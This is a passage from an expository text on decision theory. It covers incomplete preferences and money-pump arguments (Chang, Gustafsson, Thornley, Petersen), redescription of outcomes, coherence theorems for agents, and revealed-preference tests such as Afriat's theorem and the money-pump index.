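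The same example looks worse if your preferences are complete, because they are then intransitive and no utility function fits them. If you have a gap instead, your preferences are transitive, and from a menu of A, A+ and B you can sensibly take either A+ or B, because you prefer nothing on the menu to either. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) reaches a conclusion that agrees with this. It treats the small improvement as one of three possible amendments that would all yield the same result, and works out the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness. It finds that the tests need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and that arguably they reveal one only if the preferences are complete.

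Tossing a coin between the egg and the album would not show that you have a gap, because you could also toss one if you were indifferent. For this reason, Gustafsson distinguishes gaps from indifference by how they respond to small losses and gains. He argues that an agent's choices would not need to change if we replaced all of its indifference with gaps that any souring would end.

He also answers the complaint that nobody could form an opinion about every possible pair. On his account, a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way *if* one compares them, much as a calculator can work out any sum without storing them all. Completeness therefore doesn't require an infinite memory, but it does require that the comparison always produce an answer, which is what is disputed for the egg and the album.

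Gaps would also make some apparently irrational behaviour easier to defend. Suppose you choose the egg when the dealer describes the items as two treasures, and the album when he describes them as two memories. If you strictly preferred either item, one of these choices would go against that preference, but neither does if you have a gap. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) argues that the usual ban on being influenced by descriptions presupposes complete preferences.

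### Representation by several utilities

A single utility function can't represent a gap, but several functions can. Suppose you judge the egg and the album by two standards, one that stresses market value and one that stresses family memories:

| | Market value | Memories |
|---|---|---|
| Egg with an extra dollar (A+) | 10.01 | 4.01 |
| Egg (A) | 10 | 4 |
| Egg with a dollar less (A−) | 9.99 | 3.99 |
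| Album (B) | 4 | 10 |
| Piano (C) | 6 | 6 |

Under the unanimity rule, one option is at least as preferred as another if its expected utility is at least as high on *every* function in the set. You therefore strictly prefer A+ to A. The functions rank A and B differently, so you have a preferential gap between them, and an extra dollar doesn't remove it. To make you prefer the egg, we would have to add something worth more than 6 units by the standard of memories.

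In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann developed expected utility theory without completeness. His utility function gives one lottery a higher number than another whenever the agent strictly prefers it, but a higher number doesn't always mean a strict preference. For example, adding the two columns in the table gives the egg and the album 14 each, and the egg with a dollar 14.02. These numbers respect all your strict preferences, but they also rank A+ above B, where you have no preference.

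Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that using a set of utility functions avoids this loss of information. If preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, some set of utility functions represents them exactly under the unanimity rule. The set may contain infinitely many functions. If one function is enough, the preferences are complete and the representation is the same as von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

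Unanimity applies to gambles too. An even chance of the egg or the album has an expected utility of 7 by both standards, so you prefer it to the piano, which has 6 by both. Yet you don't prefer the egg to the piano, or the album to the piano. (This odd result matters for an argument below.)

### A pump with a way out

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the simplest money pump against gaps. Suppose you own the egg (A). A dealer offers you the album (B) in exchange for it. If you accept, the dealer then offers you the egg with a dollar less (A−) in exchange for the album. You have gaps between A and B and between B and A−, so you may accept each offer. If you accept both, you have the egg you started with and a dollar less.

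But your preferences don't require you to accept either offer. You can keep the egg, or take the album and stop. The pump is therefore *non-forcing*, unlike the Upfront Money Pump. Gustafsson points out that it is also a poor scheme for the dealer, who may end up trading an album for an egg.

He describes a variant in which neither first step is safe. One leads to a choice between B and A−, and the other to a choice between A and B−, the album with a dollar less. In both cases you may then choose a worse version of something you could have had. But you may also choose A or B, so this pump doesn't force a loss either.

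### Never taking less than you turned down

To block these pumps, Thornley proposes never choosing an option that you strictly disprefer to one you have already turned down. If you swap the egg for the album, you have turned down A. You prefer A to A−, so you refuse the second swap and keep the album.

Thornley argues that the policy never makes you act against your preferences, assuming your strict preferences are transitive, you know in advance what offers will come, and you use backward induction.

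Suppose you can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. The policy can conflict with your preferences at the second choice only if it forbids the option you prefer there. Say you prefer Y to Z, but the policy forbids Y because you prefer X to Y. By transitivity, you also prefer X to Z, so if you had looked ahead, you would have taken X and never reached the second choice. The policy can therefore only settle choices that your preferences leave open. Thornley says the proof extends easily to larger decision trees.

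Without the assumption about knowledge, the policy can rule out every option. Suppose you swap the egg for the album, the album burns in a fire you hadn't considered, and the dealer offers you a scratched egg. You prefer the original egg both to the scratched one and to having nothing, so the policy, read literally, forbids both accepting the offer and refusing it.

A rule about whole plans handles chance events better. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proposes one, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At each point, the agent sets aside every plan that is unacceptable by its present preferences. It then picks any remaining plan that was not dominated, at an earlier point, by another plan available then. If you had allowed for a fire, "take the album, and accept the scratched egg if the album burns" would have been better than the same plan with a refusal at the end, so you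 could accept the scratched egg. In Chang's pump, the rule gives the same answer as Thornley's policy, because the plan that ends with A− was worse from the start than keeping A.

Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule avoid both forcing and non-forcing pumps. The result holds under uncertainty for naive, sophisticated and resolute agents, although for naive agents it requires that the probability of an event not depend on what they plan to do afterwards. The proofs don't need full transitivity, only that no cycle of "at least as preferred" contains a strict preference. The backward-looking part of the rule is essential, because Petersen shows that sophisticated agents who only discard plans that are unacceptable by their present preferences can still end up worse off than they needed to be.

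### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson accepts that Chang's pump is not enough and builds a longer one, the *Precaution Money Pump*. You again own the egg. The dealer makes up to four offers and leaves as soon as you accept one. We can work backwards from the last:

| Offer | If you accept | If you refuse | What you do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Album, less $1 | Egg | Either |
| Third | Album | Egg, or album less $1 | Accept |
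| Second | Egg, less $2 | Album | Either |
| First | Egg, less $1 | Album, or egg less $2 | Accept |

At the fourth offer you have a gap, so you might accept or refuse. If you refuse the third offer, then, you might end up with the album less a dollar, which is worse than the album. You might also end up with the egg, but you don't prefer the egg to the album. Refusing has a possible downside and no possible upside, so you accept. You accept the first offer for the same reason. Refusing it might lead to a loss of $2 instead of $1, and at best leads to an album that you don't prefer to the egg less a dollar. So you pay the dollar, though you could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

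The pump relies on a rule of precaution: don't choose an option that might lead, through permissible later choices, to something worse than you could have had, if it can't lead to anything better. Gustafsson derives the part of this rule that he needs from Chang's pump, in four steps:

1. It is irrational to make both swaps, because you knowingly pay for something you could have kept.
2. If your preferences and credences are rational, an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice.
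3. The second swap is not irrational. By decision-tree separability, only the album and the soured egg matter at that point, and you have a gap between them.
4. The first swap is therefore irrational. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what you happen to do later, so it is irrational even if you go on to keep the album.

He also assumes that gaps are symmetrical. If the gap remains after a small loss on the egg's side, it also remains after some small loss on the album's side.

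The precaution rule gives strange advice when the bad result is unlikely. Suppose you think there is a 99% chance that you would keep the egg at the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer then has an expected utility of about 9.94 by market value and 4.06 by memories, compared with 4 and 10 for the album. The two standards disagree, so you don't prefer the album to taking this chance. If the egg and the album were equally good, a small risk of losing a dollar would break the tie, but they aren't equally good here.

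Gustafsson's four steps don't mention probabilities, so this calculation doesn't refute any of them. It does make their conclusion harder to accept, especially when there is no risk at all. Suppose you know that you settle every gap involving the album in the album's favour. You swap the egg for the album, certain that you will refuse the next swap, and you do. According to the fourth step, the first swap was still irrational. Gustafsson grants that this may seem puzzling, and suggests that this is because we are tempted to think it would be irrational to break your own tie-breaking rule. That view would block the argument, but it contradicts separability.

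### The objection from separability

Under Thornley's policy, what you may do now does depend on the past. If you gave up the egg for the album, you must not then take the soured egg, A−, but if you inherited the album, you may trade it for A−. Your available options are the same in both cases, the album and A−, so if rationality *requires* the policy, separability is false. Gustafsson regards the lost egg as a sunk cost, which should not affect what you do now.

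This problem resembles the one about resolute choice, but the policy requires less of you. The resolute player with Allais's preferences has to leave the switch at "risky" while preferring the sure million. You only have to keep an album that you don't consider worse than A−, so your current preferences don't count against keeping it.

You could also follow the policy without claiming that rationality requires it. Separability permits you to keep the album whatever your history, so if you always keep it, you make no irrational choice at the second offer. Gustafsson then has to locate the mistake in the first swap. But it is hard to see what you did wrong there, since you didn't prefer the egg to the album and you ended up with the album, as you expected.

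A practical drawback of the policy is that you need to remember what you have turned down. If you find the album on your shelf and have forgotten the egg, you may take A− and lose a dollar.

### Would the agent gain by completing its preferences?

An agent could avoid Chang's pump more simply by trading only for things it strictly prefers to what it has, but it can then miss an improvement. Suppose the dealer offers the album for the egg, and then the egg with an extra dollar for the album. The agent can't rank the album against the egg, so it refuses the first trade and keeps the egg (A) when it could have had the egg and a dollar (A+).

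In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell build on this weakness to argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better, by its own standards, if it commits to more complete ones. Four years earlier, Wentworth had written that there was nothing wrong with incomplete preferences.

We can illustrate the argument by treating the agent as a committee of two, in which each member can veto any trade:

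| | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 10 | 4 |
| Mushroom | 8 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 0 | 10 |

Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. It can first trade mushroom for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni. The first member vetoes the first trade and the second member vetoes the second, so the agent keeps the topping it started with.

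Now suppose the members agree in advance to always accept the first trade and to accept the second trade with probability 1/2. The agent then has an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni, instead of an even chance of anchovy or mushroom. The first member's expected utility rises from 4 to 5 and the second's from 6 to 7. The agent now behaves as if it were indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni and preferred both to mushroom, which is a complete ranking.

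In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the loss comes from the veto rule. He proposes the *Caprice Rule*, named after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. An agent that follows it will not accept an option worse than one it has already turned down, and will not settle for mushroom if it can see a way to get pepperoni. It makes at least the first trade and ends with anchovy or pepperoni, so it avoids ending with mushroom without a contract. If it can't see the later trade, it may keep the mushroom slice, but Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. An agent that never learns of the missed trade has no reason to change its preferences.

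Wentworth answers that real agents fall between these cases, because they can think ahead without knowing which trades will come. Thornley therefore extends the rule to uncertain offers. If there is a 50% chance that the pepperoni offer will come, and the agent would accept it, then taking anchovy gives the agent an even chance of ending up with pepperoni or anchovy. The first member values this gamble at 5 and mushroom at 8, while the second values the gamble at 7 and mushroom at 2. The members disagree, so neither choice is dominated. If the chance of the offer were 90%, they would value the gamble at 9 and 4.6 respectively, and both would want to trade.

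Thornley also questions whether completing a short-sighted agent's preferences always helps. Suppose a designer expects one of two situations. In the first, an agent that picks B over A will later get the chance to swap it for A+. In the second, an agent that picks A will later get the chance to swap it for B+. If the situations are equally likely and the agent picks A with probability p, it picks the option that loses an improvement with probability

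0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

The designer can't change this by making the agent always prefer A or always prefer B. If the first situation has a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4, a fixed preference for B lowers the figure to 0.4. To reduce it further, the designer has to make the agent look ahead, and an agent that looks ahead can follow the Caprice Rule.

Wentworth suspects that these small examples depend on assuming that most trades will never come up, and notes that in all of them the agent is at best indifferent between keeping its gaps and completing its preferences. Thornley concedes this point. If you acquired a preference for the album over the egg, you would start to make choices that you don't now disprefer to the alternatives, so you have no obvious reason to resist the change. An agent might therefore come to have complete preferences without losing anything, but the exchange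 doesn't show that it must complete them to avoid waste.

### Acting as if the preferences were complete

Another objection is that the policy effectively completes the agent's preferences. Once you have given up the egg for the album, you will refuse A−, just like someone who prefers the album. The more options you turn down, the more comparisons your choices settle. Thornley agrees, but says that the preferences become complete only after the agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. For instance, refusing the egg doesn't settle whether you would take the album or A+.

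Petersen calls this worry *trammelling* and answers it by distinguishing what an agent may do from what it does. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water picks one arbitrarily and sets off. We can now predict where it will end up, but both plans were permissible at the start. Petersen also proves that past choices close none of the gaps in an agent's preferences unless the agent comes across options it had not thought of, and that some gaps always remain even then.

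A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this only moves the trammelling to the beginning, where the agent picks its plan. The objection is partly right. Suppose one trade gains you 1 unit by market value and loses you 3 by memories, and another does the reverse. Each is acceptable alone, since the two standards disagree about it, but together they lose you 2 units by both standards. If you foresee both offers, refusing both is therefore better than accepting both. The separating-line argument for Wald's theorem applies here, with the two standards in place of two states of the world. If you can also toss coins between plans, every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities. Within one fully foreseen series of choices, you therefore act as if you had a single utility function.

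But the weights can change from one series to another, so you might take the egg in one, the album in a second, and the album over A+ in a third, without acting against any preference. Someone with complete preferences who would take either the egg or the album must take A+ over the album. An observer who saw only one of these series could not tell you apart from an expected utility maximiser, but no single utility function fits how you would choose in all three.

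### An argument without a pump

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue against gaps in a different way in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. Their argument concerns which outcomes are better, for a person or morally, and not only which outcomes people prefer. It relies on *negative dominance*, the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.

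Suppose two lives, a and b, are incomparable, and a slight improvement of a to a+ doesn't change this. A coin toss decides which life each of two people will have:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Carla has a+, Dan has b | Carla has b, Dan has a |
| Lottery 2 | Both have a | Both have b |

Lottery 1 gives Carla better prospects than Lottery 2, since she has an even chance of a+ or b instead of a or b, and it gives Dan the same prospects. So Lottery 1 seems better. But whichever two outcomes we compare, at least one person has a in place of b, or b in place of a. Tarsney and colleagues argue that outcomes that differ only in this way should be incomparable too. No outcome of Lottery 1 is then better than any outcome of Lottery 2, so by negative dominance Lottery 1 is not better. If we keep both principles, we have to give up the claim that a and b are incomparable.

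Someone who accepts representation by several utilities has already rejected negative dominance. An even chance of the egg or the album beats the piano by both standards in the earlier table, though neither prize does so alone. One defense of this preference is to imagine repeating the gamble. If utilities add up, a thousand independent tosses will almost certainly yield a collection of eggs and albums that beats a thousand pianos by both standards. The preference for the gamble makes sense as part of a series of such choices, and it doesn't cause any loss.

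A similar conflict arises with closed boxes. A coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and the dealer adds a dollar to the left one. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that you must prefer the left box, because it offers the same chances of the same prizes, plus a dollar. But if you could see inside, you would have a gap between the boxes whichever prize was on the left, so the rival principle permits you not to prefer the left box. The two-standard agent does prefer it, because by both standards the left box is worth 7.01 and the right is worth 7.

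The rival view has another problem. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible theory of incomplete preferences violates transitivity if it says you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse. That would expose the agent to a money pump for transitivity, which the paper describes as more serious than the one for completeness.

### Why the other axioms depend on this one

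The money pump against cycles of strict preference does not assume completeness, so the diner with cyclic preferences can be exploited even if some pairs of options are incomparable. Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. This dependence is part of Thornley's case that coherence theorems do not exist, which the section on advanced AI discusses.

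For transitivity, the remaining case is an agent who prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. We might try to exploit this agent by offering a choice between A and C, then B in exchange for C and a penny, then A in exchange for B and another penny. An agent who picks C and accepts both trades ends up with A but two pennies poorer. An agent who foresees the trades picks A at the start. Thornley's defence of his policy also has a weak point here, because it assumes that strict preferences are transitive. Petersen's weaker condition allows this pattern, so it avoids the problem.

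The effect on independence is more limited. When the player's preferences reverse outright, as in the Allais case, the pump with the glued switch uses only strict preferences, so it still works without completeness. But suppose the player prefers a sure million to a 90% chance of $5 million and has a gap between the two gambles before the coin toss. The player may then pay $100 for the glue, but may also refuse and lose nothing, so the pump is no longer forcing.

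Much therefore depends on whether apparent gaps in preferences are real. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, considers someone who compares a career as a clarinettist with one in law and is unwilling to say that they want either at least as much as the other. Their preferences may be incomplete, or they may have a complete ranking but it is indeterminate what that ranking is, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences, but works if it permits only indeterminate ones.

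## When calling behaviour consistent says something about it

An agent with preferential gaps can pass for an expected utility maximiser within a single series of choices that it foresees. A more general worry is that *every* agent can pass for one, whatever it does. If so, we learn nothing about an agent from the fact that we can view it as maximising expected utility.

The diner in the pizza story paid a penny to end up with the slice they started with. Suppose we give a utility of 1 to that exact history, including the penny, and 0 to every other history. The diner then maximised utility, because any other series of choices would have produced 0. We can show in the same way that a rock maximises utility, as does someone who refuses every trade or someone who throws the pizza at the waiter.

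A utility function can also fit what the agent would have done in other circumstances, if it awards one unit of utility for each act that matches what the agent is disposed to do at that point. Whatever the waiter offers next, the agent gets the most utility by doing what it was going to do anyway.

With such a utility function, losing the penny doesn't make the diner worse off, because they got the only history they valued. This doesn't refute the representation theorems, which concern preferences over a fixed list of outcomes and the lotteries on them. The objection depends on being free to choose the outcomes on that list after seeing what the agent does.

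### Describing outcomes more finely

A milder version of the same move keeps the toppings but includes the alternative in each description. The diner who prefers mushroom to onion now prefers "mushroom when onion was on offer" to "onion when mushroom was on offer". The three pairs of toppings give six outcomes, each belonging to only one pair. The preferences no longer form a cycle, because we can give a utility of 1 to the three outcomes the diner takes and 0 to the three they refuse.

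Sometimes the finer description is the right one. In an example by the economist Amartya Sen, a guest chooses first from a plate of cake. The guest takes the small slice when the only other slice is medium, but takes the medium slice when there is also a large one. This breaks the *contraction property*, under which someone who picks an option from a menu should still pick it when other options are removed. No ranking of the slices by size explains both choices, but good manners do, because the guest always leaves the largest slice for someone else. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. They have learned something about the acquaintance from the second invitation, so having tea there is no longer the same option.

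In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (2021), Baccelli and Mongin examine how well this defence works. They report that decision theorists saw the danger early. In 1975, for example, the psychologist Amos Tversky warned that the theory becomes empty, both as a description and as a norm, if we can interpret consequences however we like.

Tversky was discussing Allais's choices, which we can present with an urn of 100 numbered balls:

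| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, gamble | $5 million | Nothing | $1 million |
| Second choice, smaller prize | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, larger prize | $5 million | Nothing | Nothing |

In each choice, balls 12–100 pay the same under both options, so they should make no difference. Someone who takes the sure million should therefore also take the smaller prize, but many of them take the larger one. A defender of expected utility can reply that ball 11 has different outcomes in the two choices. Someone who draws it after turning down a sure million gets "nothing, with regret", whereas in the second choice they would probably have got nothing anyway and feel less regret. Described this way, the gamble and the larger prize differ on ball 11 as well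 as on balls 12–100, so the principle doesn't apply and the choices don't violate it.

Baccelli and Mongin object that this redescription is incomplete. If ball 5 comes up, a person who took the sure million has missed another $4 million and may regret that too. Once we include this regret, it is unclear which option is better. They also want a redescription to do more than stop the axiom from applying to the case. Together with the axiom, it should *imply* the choices that seemed to be a counterexample. They find that a worked-out theory of regret or disappointment can keep the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

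### Limits on redescription

The philosopher John Broome gave the problem its best-known form. His character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice says there is no cycle, because staying at home would be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome. According to Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Broome thought that transitivity would be an empty requirement if we accepted every such distinction, and he offered two remedies. The first is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second is to allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when the difference gives no reason for a preference.

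Both remedies assume that we already know which differences it is rational to care about. This is a large assumption, because the theory was supposed to allow the diner any preference among toppings. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009) describes a "moderate Humean", named after the philosopher David Hume, as someone who thinks that no single preference can be irrational but some patterns of preferences are. Broome argues that this position is unstable. Without limits on redescription, the moderate Humean can't rule out any pattern of choices that people could actually make, but setting those limits requires saying that some single preferences are irrational.

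James Dreier tried to defend the moderate position by asking what the agent cares about. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or doesn't care what the alternative was, he is inconsistent even though someone else could make up an excuse for him. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer "staying at home when the alternative was Rome" to mountaineering. No real choice could offer him both, so we have to ask him.

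Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing, so she always prefers the mountains to staying at home, but Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. She fails Dreier's test, although her reason seems as good as Maurice's. We could ask her more about Rome, but then the test would no longer be simple. Baccelli and Mongin still prefer an approach based on the agent's actual preferences to one based on possible justifications. But they doubt that questioning would settle the Allais case, where the theorist invented the two kinds of "nothing" and the person choosing may not recognise them. Dreier's approach therefore assumes that we have evidence about the agent other than their choices, and that the agent can supply it.

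Gustafsson needs a limit too, because otherwise the diner can easily escape the Upfront Money Pump. The pump relies on the diner preferring the soured onion slice, A−, to the pineapple slice, B. The diner could agree that they do, but add that they prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A", and so refuse to pay the penny. Gustafsson answers with the *Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference*, which treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been able to keep A, because the diner can predict that they won't keep it and so should treat it as already lost. He admits that this substantively restricts what people may prefer and departs from purely formal decision theory.

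He treats Maurice's preferences in the same way. Maurice may reasonably mind being a coward, and the particular alternative matters only because it affects whether he is one. He can stay at home instead of mountaineering without being a coward, for instance if a doctor has told him to rest. If he would still rather go mountaineering in that case, his preferences really are cyclic and the money pump works against him.

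Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects all such limits. Suppose someone has an irrational preference for x over y and pays to get x. Schwarz thinks she is pursuing what she wants perfectly well, and that any fault is in her preference. Under Broome's or Gustafsson's principle, we would instead have to give x and y the same utility and conclude that she violates expected utility theory. Schwarz accepts that without limits every kind of behaviour fits the theory, since we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in that way. He suspects much of the dispute is verbal. Economists define utility over goods such as money because they want to predict what people will buy, whereas philosophers want a general account of how goals and beliefs bear on action.

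Schwarz seems right about the person who pays for x. But his view also means we can't find fault with the diner's trades until we know from some other source what the diner wants. To learn anything from behaviour alone, we have to decide in advance what the utilities may depend on.

### When only the end matters

One way to do this is to let utility depend only on how things end up. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an online essay, illustrates this with a game. A player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99, has ten turns to change it, and scores points only for the final number. On each turn, the player picks one of four operations: add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, or apply a rule that halves n if it is even and changes it to 3n + 1 if it is odd.

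A player who plans ahead can keep a table of the best score they can still reach from each number on each turn. From 23, the operations lead to 25, 22, 23 (because doubling does nothing here) and 70, so the entry for 23 must equal the highest of the entries for those four numbers one turn later. If the table has 90 for 23, but the four later entries are 55, 38, 40 and 70, we can tell that the table is wrong without knowing how many points any final number is worth.

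This check doesn't work if the player can also score along the way. If we suppose that any move from 23 on that turn earns 20 points, the entry of 90 is correct. We can explain away any other error in the same way.

Wentworth and Lorell turned this idea into a small theorem about policies. At each step, an agent sees the current state and picks the next one from those within reach, with no randomness. Only the final state has value. Some policies are optimal only if every final state is equally valuable. No real goal about the final state can explain these policies, because every policy is optimal when the values are equal.

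Suppose a traveller moves among three towns, A, B and C, and can get from any town to any other in a day. Only where they are on the last day matters. The traveller's policy is always to stay put:

- From A, the traveller could have reached B or C but ends in A, so A must be worth at least as much as B and C.
- From B, the traveller ends in B, so B must be worth at least as much as A and C.
- From C, the traveller ends in C, so C must be worth at least as much as A and B.

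All three towns must therefore have the same value. If they were worth 3, 2 and 1, a traveller who started in C would end with 1 when they could have had 3.

Other policies are compatible with valuing some towns more than others. A traveller who always heads for A could value A at 1 and the other towns at 0. A traveller who stays put in A or B but leaves C for A must value A and B equally, but can value C less.

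For the general proof, let V(s, t) be the best final value the agent can reach from state s at time t. Working backwards from the end, V(s, t) is the highest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ the agent can reach next. A policy is optimal exactly when it always leads to a next state with this highest value.

Suppose an optimal policy moves to X when it could have moved to Y. Then V(X) is at least as high as V(Y). Following the policy from X to the end leads to a final state with value V(X), and the same holds for Y, so the final state reached from X is worth at least as much as the one reached from Y. Every choice gives a comparison of this kind. If two choices give opposite comparisons between the same final states, those states must have equal values. The same is true of the states in a longer loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

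If such loops connect all the final states, only equal values fit the policy. Otherwise, we can group states that share a loop. The remaining comparisons between groups never form a cycle, so we can number the groups in an order that agrees with them. The policy is optimal for these numbers, which are not all the same.

The theorem covers only cases without uncertainty, so unlike Savage's theorem or Wald's, it doesn't yield any probabilities. It also requires the agent to see the whole state at every step. If the traveller were unsure which town they were in, the best move would depend on what they had learned so far, so a single value for each town would not be enough to determine it.

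The theorem also rules out no behaviour when the agent can reach each end by only one path. Suppose someone walks through a maze whose paths keep branching and never rejoin. Whatever route they take, we can say they wanted to reach the place where it ends. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* points out that every policy counts as consistent in such an environment.

This is why the test is easy to pass when final states include their histories. If we count "in B, having stayed there throughout" and "in B, having come from A" as different final states, there is only one way to reach each. A traveller who always stays put is then optimal for a goal that assigns 1 to every history without a journey and 0 to the rest. The theorem has content only if different paths can lead to the same result, and we have to decide which results count as the same.

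Someone who fails the test may also have good aims. Another commenter on the essay describes Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour all the time. Our traveller may dislike travelling. If each journey lowers their utility by one unit, staying put is optimal as long as the towns' values differ by no more than one unit. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about agents that are only roughly optimal. If the traveller never misses out on more than one unit by staying put, the towns' values can differ by at most one unit.

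### What shoppers reveal

Economists have long studied the same problem with purchases. In 1938, Paul Samuelson began the theory of *revealed preference*, which treats buying one basket of goods when another was affordable as evidence of a preference for the first. According to Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What were you thinking?*, the early work aimed to show that economists could model people as maximising utility without assuming that anyone calculates it. (This Samuelson is Larry, not Paul.)

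Suppose a shopper buys apples and oranges in two different weeks:

| | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 oranges | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 orange | $5 | $4 |

In week 1, the shopper could have bought the second basket and had a dollar left for more fruit. If more fruit is always better, they must strictly prefer the first basket to the second. In week 2, by the same reasoning, they must strictly prefer the second to the first. No utility function that increases with each kind of fruit fits both purchases.

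The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that cycles like this are the only obstacle. One basket is "revealed preferred" to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more. By Afriat's theorem, a finite list of purchases fits some utility function that increases with each good if and only if no cycle of revealed preferences contains a step where the rejected basket was strictly cheaper.

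The proof builds the utility function from the prices. Suppose another shopper faces the same prices but buys 2 apples and 1 orange in week 1, and 1 apple and 2 oranges in week 2. Each basket costs $4 when bought and would have cost $5 in the other week. If we define a basket's utility as the lower of its costs in the two weeks, both baskets have a utility of 4. Any basket the shopper could have bought for $4 in week 1 has a utility of at most 4, because its utility can't exceed its week 1 cost. The same holds in week 2, so both purchases maximise utility. For longer lists of purchases, Afriat's construction multiplies each week's costs by a suitable positive number and adds a constant, then takes the lowest result.

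Without the assumption that more is better, the theorem would be trivial, because we could give every basket the same utility, just as we could give every town the same value. The shopper's tastes must also stay the same, and an orange must count as the same good in both weeks. If we treat "an orange when oranges are expensive" as a separate good, even the first shopper counts as consistent.

If prices never change and only the shopper's budget does, any series of purchases that uses up the budget passes, because a more expensive basket can never be revealed worse than a cheaper one. We could explain all the purchases by ranking the baskets by cost. So we learn little from a pass unless the prices gave the shopper a real opportunity to fail.

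### Degrees of incoherence

A real shopper may fail Afriat's test because of one careless purchase, so economists also measure how badly they fail. Afriat's *efficiency index* measures how much waste we have to tolerate before the purchases count as consistent. We choose a fraction e and count a rejected basket as evidence of a preference only if it cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. The index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear, so a consistent shopper scores 1. The first shopper spent $5 each week and could have bought the other basket for $4, so their index is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.

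The *money-pump index*, which Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed in 2011, measures how much a trader could make from the cycle as a share of what the shopper spends. The trader buys the first basket for $4 at week 2's prices and sells it to the shopper for $5 at week 1's prices. The trader then buys the second basket for $4 at week 1's prices and sells it to the shopper for $5 at week 2's prices. The shopper spends $10 on baskets that cost the trader $8, so the trader makes $2 and the index is 2 ÷ 10 = 20%.

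In this example, both indices put the waste at a fifth of spending, but they can differ because the efficiency index depends on the weakest step in the cycle, while the money-pump index adds up the waste over all the steps. Suppose the other basket would have cost $4 in week 1 but $4.90 in week 2. The efficiency index rises to 4.90 ÷ 5 = 0.98, because ignoring savings of 2% removes one of the two comparisons, and the other can't form a cycle alone. But the trader could still make $1.10 out of $10, so the money-pump index is 11%.

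Both indices rely on the recorded prices, so they measure waste in what the shopper actually bought, not everything the shopper could lose. A person with strongly cyclic preferences could look nearly consistent if prices hardly varied when they shopped.

### A weaker kind of consistency

A consistency test can also rule out some behaviour without requiring expected utility. Gilboa and Samuelson consider a fund manager who has to justify her decisions to her investors. For each uncertain investment, she states the certain payoff that she considers equally good. The payoffs are in units of utility, and the list of possible states is fixed, but nobody has told her how likely the states are. The test is whether one set of beliefs could explain all her evaluations.

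Suppose there are two states, which correspond to different long-run effects of global warming. The manager values three investments at 0.4 each:

| Investment | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Her value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

No single probability fits. The first investment is worth 0.4 only if state 1 has a probability of 0.4, and the third is worth 0.4 only if state 2 does. But the two probabilities must add up to 1.

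The manager can reply that nobody knows the probabilities, so she considers a range of them and values each investment at its lowest expected payoff. If the probability of state 1 could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the lowest expected payoff is 0.4 for both the first and third investments. All three evaluations fit this rule, which is called *maxmin expected utility*. They match the buying prices of the agent who would pay at most 40 cents for a ticket on either side of a coin.

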